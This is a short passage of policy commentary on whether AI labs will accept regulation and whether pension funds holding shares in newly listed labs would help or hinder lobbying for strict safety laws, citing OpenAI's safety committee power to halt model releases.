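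The labs may resist regulation less than expected. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day. A lab that would lose customers by slowing down alone can still favor a rule that also slows its competitors. But labs that agree on limits in principle may still oppose a particular rule. Pension funds could be useful in that debate as investors who want the labs to do well, but not regardless of the consequences.

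Pension funds didn't need shares in the labs for any of this. The 2023 statement came more than three years before SpaceX or Anthropic listed, and governments had imposed duties on the labs before those listings without help from public shareholders. No investor in a listed lab has power close to that of the safety committee of OpenAI's foundation. Stokel-Walker reports that under OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the company must let the committee halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

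Listing could help investors lobby by giving them better information and giving politicians a reason to treat them as having a stake. But it could also make them less willing to lobby for a strict safety law, because the law would lower the value of their own shares in the labs.
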